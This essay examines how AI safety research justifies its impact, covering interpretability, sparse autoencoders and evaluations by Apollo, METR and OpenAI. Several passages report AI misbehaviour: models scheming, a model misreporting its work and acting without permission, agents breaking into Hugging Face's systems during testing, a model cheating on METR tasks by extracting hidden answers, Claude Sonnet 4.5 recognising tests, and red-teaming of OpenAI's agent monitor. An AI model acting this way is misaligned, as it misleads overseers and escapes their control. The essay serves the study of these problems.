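Bau believes AI researchers are in Galileo's position. Until now, humans were the only example of rational thought that anyone could study closely. AI is a second example, and researchers can take it apart to run experiments on old questions about meaning and belief.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he had long been working on the deepest scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed, rewrote a paragraph and said he hadn't meant to recommend "idle random musings." The corrected story is still a good argument for curiosity. Galileo couldn't have guessed what he would see, and he had no theory of how seeing it would do good. But he had a question, and he could tell which answer the moons supported.

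Bau thinks the most important reason for interpretability is to help people learn what AI systems know, rather than pure science. He cites a paper by Lisa Schut as evidence that people can learn things from AI systems that no human knew before. The paper is relevant to "microscope AI", another entry on Nanda's list, which means studying a trained model to learn what it has discovered without putting it to use. Segerie had dismissed this idea, partly because a study of the chess program AlphaZero had looked only for concepts that people already had. Schut's paper weakens Segerie's claim that learning something radically new from a model's internals is too hard, though one success doesn't make microscope AI a plan for safety.

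Potts, a Stanford professor, has seen researchers dismiss several subjects that later became central to AI, including neural networks, and is wary of steering anyone away from a topic. He lists other fields that people once thought irrelevant: theoretical physics until the atomic bomb, number theory until modern encryption, and information theory until digital communication. The atomic bomb is an awkward example for anyone who hopes that understanding will make the world safer. Like Ngo's example of Darwin, the list also leaves out the fields that never mattered.

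Potts says he still has no success story for interpretability in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the long term. He advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". A researcher who agrees with him can drop her theory of impact on safety and say she is doing basic science.

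Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability has had enough time. They argue that after years of effort it has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a flawed assumption at its foundation. "Failed" seems too strong, given findings such as the features that affect whether a model admits it doesn't know something. But people who defend curiosity-driven research should say how long they would wait for results. In 2023, a commenter on Segerie's essay complained that people had been making the same hopeful arguments for more than seven years.

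Another researcher asked Ngo whether curiosity had also led people to build dangerous AI. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field later put this aside to chase measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to find ways the past fits his theory.

Google DeepMind's compromise is to let researchers follow their curiosity and then check the result with a practical task. In 2026 a critic called this a trap. The critic said the field has two measures of success, understanding a model and changing how it behaves. Methods that look inside a model take more work than methods that don't. So if both compete only on results, the work that survives will be whatever produced the best numbers, and researchers will stop asking whether they learned anything. The critic's example was a language model that describes another model's activations in words.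 It could be useful for monitoring without explaining anything, and its developers warn that it may describe things that aren't there.

The critic concluded that researchers should commit to one goal or the other. That seems too strict, because a practical task can also test understanding. One of Google DeepMind's examples is predicting which changes to a model's instructions will stop it from behaving badly. Someone who has only found a trick that works can't predict this for cases she hasn't tried.

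### A question and a prediction

Researchers can make a claim about understanding specific by stating the question they want to answer and a prediction that would test the answer. The question should have at least two possible answers, unlike "How does the model work?" The workshop organiser's example is whether the model plans ahead or uses many separate rules of thumb. The answer would also matter for safety, since some of the worst scenarios involve a model that plans.

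The researcher should predict something she hasn't already seen, and the result should come out differently if she is wrong. A well-known project on the board game Othello did this well. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves, without showing it a board. The model might have learned only which moves tend to follow which, or it might have been keeping track of the pieces. If it was keeping track, changing the position stored in its activations should change the moves it predicted, and it did. Segerie calls the work "really cool", though he suggests that the model's skill at the game should have been enough to settle the question. More generally, if a colleague who has only seen the model's behaviour can make the same prediction just as confidently, the researcher hasn't shown that looking inside taught her anything.

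The researcher with the autoencoder can now rewrite the words "better understanding of model internals":

"If the model still represents the true answer when it lies because we told it to, we will be able to use our autoencoder to pick the true answer out of four at least 70 percent of the time. When the model is honestly mistaken, we will do no better than chance (25 percent)."

If both predictions hold, she has used the autoencoder to find a difference between lying and being wrong, which her detector needs. If she can pick out the true answer both when the model is lying and when it is wrong, the model may represent the true answer even when it isn't lying, and her detector could mistake honest errors for lies. If she can't pick it out in either case, she has no reason to think these parts of the model will reveal a lie.

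She wants to understand whether the model represents the truth while it is lying. She could get the true answer more easily by asking the model again without telling it to lie, but she wouldn't learn this.

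## Who would act on the result: the case of AI evaluations

Finding out whether a model still represents the truth while it lies teaches us something about models, even if nobody acts on the result. Evaluations are harder to defend on those grounds, because most of them score one model that its developer will soon replace, and the score does good only if it changes somebody's decision.

The size of the benefit depends on that decision as well as on the quality of the test. In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and holding back any model would lose 20 units of benefit. Without a test, the company would release the model, for an expected loss of 10 units (0.1 × 100). An evaluation then becomes available that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10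 percent of safe ones. If the company holds back whatever the evaluation flags, it will still release a dangerous model 2 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 2 units, and it will hold back a model 17 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 3.4. Its total expected loss falls from 10 to 5.4. If it releases flagged models anyway, the loss stays at 10.

If an evaluator then halves both kinds of error, the careful company's loss falls to 3.7 and the careless company's loss stays the same. She would do more good by persuading the careless company to act on the crude test.

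### Four questions

An evaluator can check whether her work has a link to a decision by answering four questions:

1. Who reads the result?
2. Which of their decisions does it bear on?
3. What score would change that decision?
4. What would they do if nobody ran the test?

A common theory of impact for AI evaluations is "this will inform policymakers". It doesn't specify which policymakers, though ministers, their advisers, regulators and members of parliament have very different powers. It doesn't identify a decision the result would affect or a score that would change it, and a high score and a low one would inform people equally well. It also leaves out what these people would have done without the test. If they were about to pass a law anyway, the evaluation didn't affect that decision.

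An invented statement that answers all four might read, "In March, a health regulator will decide whether hospitals may use this model to draft prescriptions. If the model misses more than one in 200 dangerous drug combinations, the regulator will require a pharmacist to check every draft. Without our test, the regulator would rely on the developer's figures." The statement could be false, but a reviewer could check it by phoning the regulator.

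A test can do good by leading a company to stop something, but also by letting it release a safe model it would otherwise have held back.

### What evaluators say their work is for

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists many pathways, and Apollo had already published a short version when it announced itself, so its statement of purpose was not an afterthought. The main pathways for evaluations, and for audits in general, come with someone who would act:

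| Pathway | Who would act | What they would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find a dangerous model before release. | Its developer | Keep it from the public, or from tools such as internet access |
| Tests show whether a method of aligning models works. | Safety researchers | Drop methods that fail and try others |
| Demonstrations convince people that the danger is real. | Policymakers, developers and the public | Support rules that require safety measures or slow AI down |
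| Developers know that an audit is coming. | Developers | Take more care in training and release |
| Audits delay new models. | Safety researchers | Use the extra time |

None of these has a score, which is understandable in a general document. Apollo was open about how much depended on other people, since auditors could only give advice and developers decided whether to follow it. Apollo wrote that "there is not much point in doing audits" if the advice doesn't lead to interventions that improve safety. It therefore assumed that regulation would eventually require particular actions after particular results. It also wanted regulators to choose the auditors, because an auditor with a few large customers has a reason to please them.

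Apollo also hoped that audits would make AI a less risky investment and so attract more money to it. That is in tension with the hope of buying time. An audit could delay one dangerous model and still speed up the industry as a whole, but someone who counts both delay and growth as successes will find it hard to say what would count as failure.

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research says that evaluations of scheming are now its second priority, because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. Its first is a "science of scheming", which studies whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. This is some evidence that its original reason was real, because Apollo moved its effort when it saw how little it could learn from tests of today's models. The new work is further from a decision-maker,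 though. Apollo says that the research will lead to better evaluations, but doesn't name a decision that depends on the results. Apollo also has a new team that sells a monitor for AI coding agents. The monitor can block forbidden actions as they happen, and the decision-makers are the customer's security staff, who set limits on what agents may do.

METR, which measures what advanced models can do without human help, has a broader stated purpose. It says it publishes evidence about AI's capabilities and risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes." Like "policymakers," "the world" doesn't identify who would act on the evidence. But METR has helped create specific decision-makers by prototyping a way for developers to link their planned safeguards to measured capabilities. It says that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. Such a policy specifies in advance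 which decision a result would affect and what score would change it, though a company can rewrite its own policy. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR (2025) wrote that each of its lines of work would feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk.

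Both organisations now want to examine what happens inside AI companies as well as finished models. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, and that outsiders should also examine its training, including how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to give the public evidence about the AI systems they use internally. The public can't directly stop a company from using a model, so this pathway still depends on voters or regulators acting on the evidence.

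A smaller project had a clearer user. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can fix these one by one, so nobody needs to agree on a threshold first.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In August and September 2026, OpenAI acted on tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

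On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after recent tests and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that this score was contaminated, which can happen when a model has seen the answers in training, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

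OpenAI then decided to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, with wider access for defenders later. It is clear who read the result and what they decided. The answer about the score is less exact, because "many" systems could mean five or fifty, so OpenAI had to use its judgement. Without the tests, it would presumably have offered Astra's abilities more widely. OpenAI ran the tests, wrote the threshold and judged its own safeguards to be good enough for release, so outsiders have to trust it at each step.

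Test scores were not the only reason for OpenAI's caution. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluation can therefore do direct harm, which its theory of impact should count against it. OpenAI based a new test on the incident, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use. This seems to mean that a model that fails can't be used inside the company, in which case the decision is part of the test's design.

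Later in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, since it didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was better in other respects, including finishing difficult work without help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision.

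This is a better example than the limits on Astra because it is clearer what would have happened otherwise. The launch was days or weeks away, and the company's conference for software developers was the next day. But Jain described the bar in words, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI's agents had also caused embarrassing incidents that summer, and its chief executive had just endorsed a call to slow down. The same scores might not have stopped the launch a year earlier. If so, the tests would still have been useful, but their effect would have depended on how worried the company already was.

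### Scores that don't support the conclusion

In other cases a company publishes scores and a conclusion, and critics dispute that the conclusion came from the scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the companies usually didn't explain why the results, which often looked strong, showed the models were safe. They also often didn't say what result would have changed their minds.

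On his website, AI Lab Watch, he gives the example of OpenAI's biology tests. Its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them and did well on a fourth, which OpenAI said was close to its ceiling. OpenAI still concluded its models were only "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results to human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

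He also argues that companies often make their models look weaker than they are by giving them too few tools or attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with more care, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. In a test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt at each task, but the score was about 0.72 when it counted several attempts. A threshold of 0.5 would have led to opposite decisions about the same model, so a threshold is useful only if people agree beforehand how to run the test.

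A company might have good reasons that it didn't publish, and its experts may weigh many tests together instead of relying on one. Stein-Perlman's point still holds, because readers can't check reasons they can't see. He thinks companies should find it easy to say what would change their minds, but that is probably too optimistic, since a company that names a threshold may have to stop when it reaches it.

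OpenAI has since changed its position on biology. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in biology and chemistry and adds matching safeguards, so OpenAI no longer has to argue that its newest models fall below that threshold. But *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out context that readers need to decide how far to trust a score, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

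METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does much better on context, but its main measurement failed. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

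| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement. Based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

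METR's conclusion did not come from its time horizon estimate, since it would have been the same whether the estimate was 11 hours or 270. METR was not rationalizing, because it said openly where the conclusion came from. But a theory of impact in which OpenAI uses the time horizon to decide when to add safeguards would have failed in this case. The cheating was probably a more useful finding than the time horizon.

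The model's misbehaviour was obvious and OpenAI had reported it, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR added that it could become *more* worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Some evidence could still reassure METR. It says that deep access to the company's internal systems could distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, but that ordinary testing before release can't.

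METR also warned readers not to treat its report as formal oversight. OpenAI had the right to review the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

Outside evaluators can be just as unsure what their scores should lead to. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and recommended that the company not deploy it. In a later comparison in its *All Science Papers*, Apollo found that the released version schemed about half as often in tests that gave it no goal and no encouragement, but found no significant change in tests that pushed it strongly towards a goal. Apollo wrote that it was uncertain whether its recommendation had been right or too cautious, and promised more targeted recommendations in future. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic improved the model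 because of Apollo's advice. If Apollo and Anthropic had agreed beforehand what rate of scheming was too high, Apollo would at least have known whether the early version exceeded it.

### What the score measures

A decision-maker who faithfully follows a score can still go wrong if it measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure beyond a model's capability. They ran many language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined each model's results into a single capability score, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

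Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. One example was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A company could make its model larger, see its truthfulness score rise, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. Scores on other benchmarks, including some that measure social bias, didn't follow capability closely, so a better score on those is stronger evidence of deliberate effort.

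A test that tracks capability can still be useful. Scores on a test of whether a model can build cyberattacks should rise as models improve, because the test is there to warn people. Ren and colleagues' criticism applies when a researcher says that a rising score shows her field is making AI safer. The models Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and someone would have to repeat the calculation to learn which current benchmarks track capability.

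A score can also mislead when the model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour such as blackmail, the rate was 0 percent. Researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. A company that had promised to release only models below 1 percent would have released the model based on the first figure and withheld it based on the second. More runs of the original test would not have helped, because the model could have recognised those too.

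The 8 percent isn't the true rate either, since changing a model's activations can disturb it in other ways. But it undermines the assumption that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use, and much of the field's impact depends on that assumption. Apollo Research also reports that models look more aligned when they reason about being watched. Evaluators are the first people who need to act on the Sonnet 4.5 result, because they have to decide how much weight to give their older scores.

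### Measuring before anyone needs it

Some evaluators would say that the four questions come too early, because nobody can use a measurement until it exists. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and governments didn't agree on a climate treaty until 1992. If a funder had asked Keeling at the start which minister would act on his readings, he would have had no answer. But if he had waited until governments cared, nobody could have gone back to collect the missing decades of data.

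METR's work is a more direct example. Its list of model evaluations goes back to March 2023. When its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which it could do only because somebody had measured the earlier models. Developers also couldn't have tied safeguards to measured capabilities if nobody had worked out how to measure them.

This is a good defence of measurements that someone will want to compare with later ones. It is weaker for a one-off test of a single model. An evaluator who relies on it should keep her method consistent enough for comparison, and she can still describe the kind of decision she expects. Keeling couldn't name a minister, but he could say that a steady rise in his readings would mean carbon dioxide was building up in the air. It also helps to give a date by which someone should be using the results. People remember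 Keeling's measurements, like the examples of Darwin and Galileo, because they turned out to matter.

A researcher who names a user also needs to find out what that user wants. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, criticized interpretability research for neglecting this. Researchers often justified interpretable models by saying that people such as doctors wouldn't trust a system they couldn't understand, but their papers rarely identified who needed an explanation or what for. Lipton wanted them to ask what exactly these people wouldn't accept, what they wanted instead, and whether that was reasonable and feasible.

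Lipton's questions apply equally to evaluations. A developer's safety team may want to know which of its five existing benchmarks to trust, rather than want another one, or it may need an answer within two days of the end of training. An evaluator can learn this by talking to the team for an hour, and it could change what she builds.

### The sample statement, with a decision-maker

The researcher with the autoencoder has a target for her detector (at least 80 percent of lies caught, at most 1 percent of honest answers flagged), but she doesn't yet know who would want it. Suppose she talks to the person at an AI company who approves new models for work without supervision, and learns that this person worries about models that report finishing work they haven't done. She could then write:

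"The company's head of deployment has to sign off before a model may work without a person approving each step. She will run our detector on 1,000 of the model's reports about its own work. If it flags more than 20 as lies, she will keep requiring human approval. Without our detector, she would rely on a second model that only reads the reports."

The number 20 comes from the detector's error rates. If the model never lied, the detector would flag up to 10 honest reports in 1,000. If the model lied in 1.3 percent of its reports, the detector would also flag about 10 of the 13 lies, for a total of about 20. So the head of deployment is deciding not to accept a model that lies more than about once in 80 reports. The researcher can ask her whether that is the limit she wants. If she would accept only one lie in 1,000, the detector is not accurate enough to help her, because it would flag about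 11 reports for such a model and about 10 for an honest one.

She might also say that she would never delay a launch because of a detector's findings. In that case, the researcher has learned from one conversation that they need a different decision-maker or a different project.

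## Statements that do not change when results arrive: the case of sparse autoencoders

A researcher who learns that her detector is too inaccurate for its user has a reason to rewrite her theory of impact. If she leaves it unchanged, either she expected the result or her theory never depended on it. Halley's prediction needed no revision when the comet returned because he had named the year. The statement "Better understanding of model internals will help make advanced AI safe" would also need no revision, whatever a researcher found with her autoencoder, but only because it contains no prediction.

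A reader who sees the same sentence before and after a result can't tell which explanation is true. He has to know what the researcher would have written if the result had gone the other way, and the best evidence of that is something she wrote before she knew the result.

A statement that changes can be just as suspicious, because a researcher can rewrite her reason after every failure until it fits the results. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such changes.

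### Lakatos on revising a theory

Lakatos noticed that scientists rarely drop a good theory because one prediction fails. They keep its central idea and change an assumption around it, and he thought they were often right to. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

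Mercury strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers looked for it and never found it. If he had replied that Vulcan was invisible, he would have saved Newton's theory without adding anything new to check.

Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain failures that have already happened. A degenerating programme can recover, so he didn't think scientists had to abandon one at once, but he thought they should be honest about its record.

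Some revisions to a theory of impact make a prediction that can soon be checked, and others don't. Suppose a researcher's detector misses most lies told in French. She could write that her training examples were all in English, and that adding 500 French ones will bring the detector up to 80 percent. Or she could write that the project was always about how models represent truth. Either statement keeps the project going, but only the one about French examples could turn out to be wrong next month.

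### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

An SAE starts from an activation x, a list of numbers that a language model computes at one point in a text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with a small Gemma model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number for each of the SAE's parts. Their SAEs had 73,728 parts, of which at most a few hundred had a nonzero number for any one activation. The decoder has a direction for each part, which is also a list of 2,304 numbers. It multiplies each direction by the part's number in z and adds the results together to get x̂, an attempt to rebuild x.

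Researchers adjust both halves over a great deal of text (500 million word fragments in this case) to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the numbers in z multiplied by λ, a constant that researchers choose. Some newer versions limit the number of active parts instead.

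For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, (3, 4). Two parts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single part with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also do this with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours parts that match combinations the model often uses. Researchers hope that those combinations are concepts, but the formula does not reward a part for meaning something to people.

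The hope for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have numbers by giving each concept its own direction. If SAEs recovered those directions, a person could read any activation as a short list of named concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up SAEs because it thought they might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much of its other work far easier.

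### A measure that could not disappoint

The first results were encouraging. In 2023, researchers used SAEs to find features in small models that responded to DNA sequences or legal language, and others soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In an undated progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and scale them to larger models.

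The team spent much of 2024 on this work. It later wrote that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that set off the interest, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It had shown that nothing broke at a larger scale, and it had designed SAEs with a smaller reconstruction error at the same sparsity. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error would be good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) said of the measure, "this is a number and we can try to do better on this."

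Korznikov and colleagues later showed that this number is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the directions that make up the activations. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen themselves, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. In their more realistic setting, where some directions appeared far more often than others, four kinds of SAE all accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth found 43 percent.

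### Predictions that failed

The team learned more once it asked what SAEs could be used for. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something possible that simpler tools don't. "In some sense, we have a hammer and are looking for a nail," they wrote. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request that were not in the detector's training data.

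Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe using only a few SAE parts would rely on the concepts that matter, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test requests contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capital letters. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

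The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE part could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 parts could, and it also did well on new requests of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that it would do better on those.

Smith and colleagues first suspected that their SAEs did poorly because they had trained them on ordinary text instead of conversations. They could test this explanation by training the SAEs further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructed activations instead of the original ones. The score fell by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs were losing information that the probes needed.

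A commenter thought the test was unfair to SAEs, because a linear probe learns whatever people have labelled as harmful, whereas an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different idea of harm. The commenter proposed testing instead whether SAEs could predict when the model would refuse a request. If SAEs find the model's own concepts, they should do better than probes at this. Without such a test, the objection could be used to dismiss any bad result, since a critic can always say that the model has its own concepts.

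Smith and colleagues listed other possible explanations for the result. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may not have learned the right ones. They ended up more confused about whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. This uncertainty weakens the result as evidence against SAEs, but it also means the original argument for SAE probes was weaker than they had thought.

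The Google DeepMind team wrote that one failure at one task wouldn't have been enough to change its plans, and that it was more worried by how few convincing successes anyone had found. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes in deliberately difficult conditions, where the researchers also expected SAEs to have an advantage. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers admit that early successes kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare with. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors of the paper, so it isn't fully independent of Google DeepMind's result, but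 its findings are more believable because the researchers had hoped for the opposite.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested. Google DeepMind's team says that during its SAE work it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this easier, though it doesn't cite a prediction written at the time. By its account, a much simpler method worked best. Researchers took the model's activations for one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, subtracted one from the other, and used the resulting direction to steer the model.

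### Uses that held up

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They removed such accidental patterns before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from the SAEs too.

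Google DeepMind lists three other successes. Researchers discovered that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, extracted a hidden goal that others had deliberately given a model, and found a model planning ahead, though this last result came from a related tool rather than an SAE. The team concludes that SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that building a dataset and training a simple probe works better when researchers already know what they are looking for.

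Comparisons with simpler methods weaken even these successes. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental patterns in data without using SAEs. In the hidden goal experiment, the researchers could search the model's training data, and a small part of it was obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind's team therefore thinks some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search," though it still considers the experiment great work.

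### What researchers found in 2026

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models by comparing them with SAEs that could hardly learn. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start. If the usual tests show that an SAE has learned real concepts, these restricted versions should have done much worse on them.

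| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random components |
|---|---|---|
| How well it rebuilds activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can describe its parts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few parts identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing parts edits the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the decoder that moved "only slightly" could still learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It could therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real concept at right angles to that start (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found meaningful parts. That is a problem for anyone who relied on those tests in 2024,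 but it doesn't prove that the parts are meaningless.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend SAEs against an earlier finding that simple methods steer models better. In the test they used, a model has to follow an instruction while working in a concept such as baseball, and another model grades the answer. They suspected that the SAE features were poorly labeled because language models had written the labels. So they matched features to the tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, SAE steering came close to the earlier study's score for a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but it still scored lower than simply asking the model to mention the concept.

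This is progress in Lakatos's terms, because they blamed the labels, predicted that better ones would help, and were right. They also checked the method on a layer of the model they hadn't used to develop it. But the method picked out the 50 best matches between parts and tags, so it shows that SAEs can steer well on concepts they represent clearly, which may not include the concept somebody needs. An SAE that needs labelled examples has also lost much of its advantage, which was finding concepts without them.

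Others now propose SAEs as tools for auditors. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses SAE parts as variables to compare a group of models. The table below lists the main reasons for SAE work alongside the results.

| Date | Reason for the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Split a model's activity into parts that people can name | Nameable parts in small models |
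| First half of 2024 | Make any activation readable (Google DeepMind) | SAEs worked on larger models, but the team learned little about its main question |
| March 2025 | Do something useful that simpler tools can't (Smith and colleagues) | Worse than linear probes on unfamiliar requests, but helpful for cleaning data |
| December 2025 | Discover things nobody was looking for (Google DeepMind) | Several discoveries, but no gain over a simple method on Sonnet 4.5 |
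| February 2026 | Find out whether standard tests detect meaningful parts (Korznikov and colleagues) | Partly random SAEs scored almost as well |
| May 2026 | Control what a model writes about (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Close to fine-tuning with better labels, but behind prompting |

The rows come from different groups, so a difference between two rows doesn't necessarily mean that a team changed its reason. Only Google DeepMind's team gives different reasons in different rows.

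### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025 the team made SAE research a lower priority because the method didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in it. In December it announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, having found progress disappointing in its own work and other people's. The team seems to pass the test for rationalization, because it changed what it did when results went against its reason for the work, even though it had spent most of a year on it.

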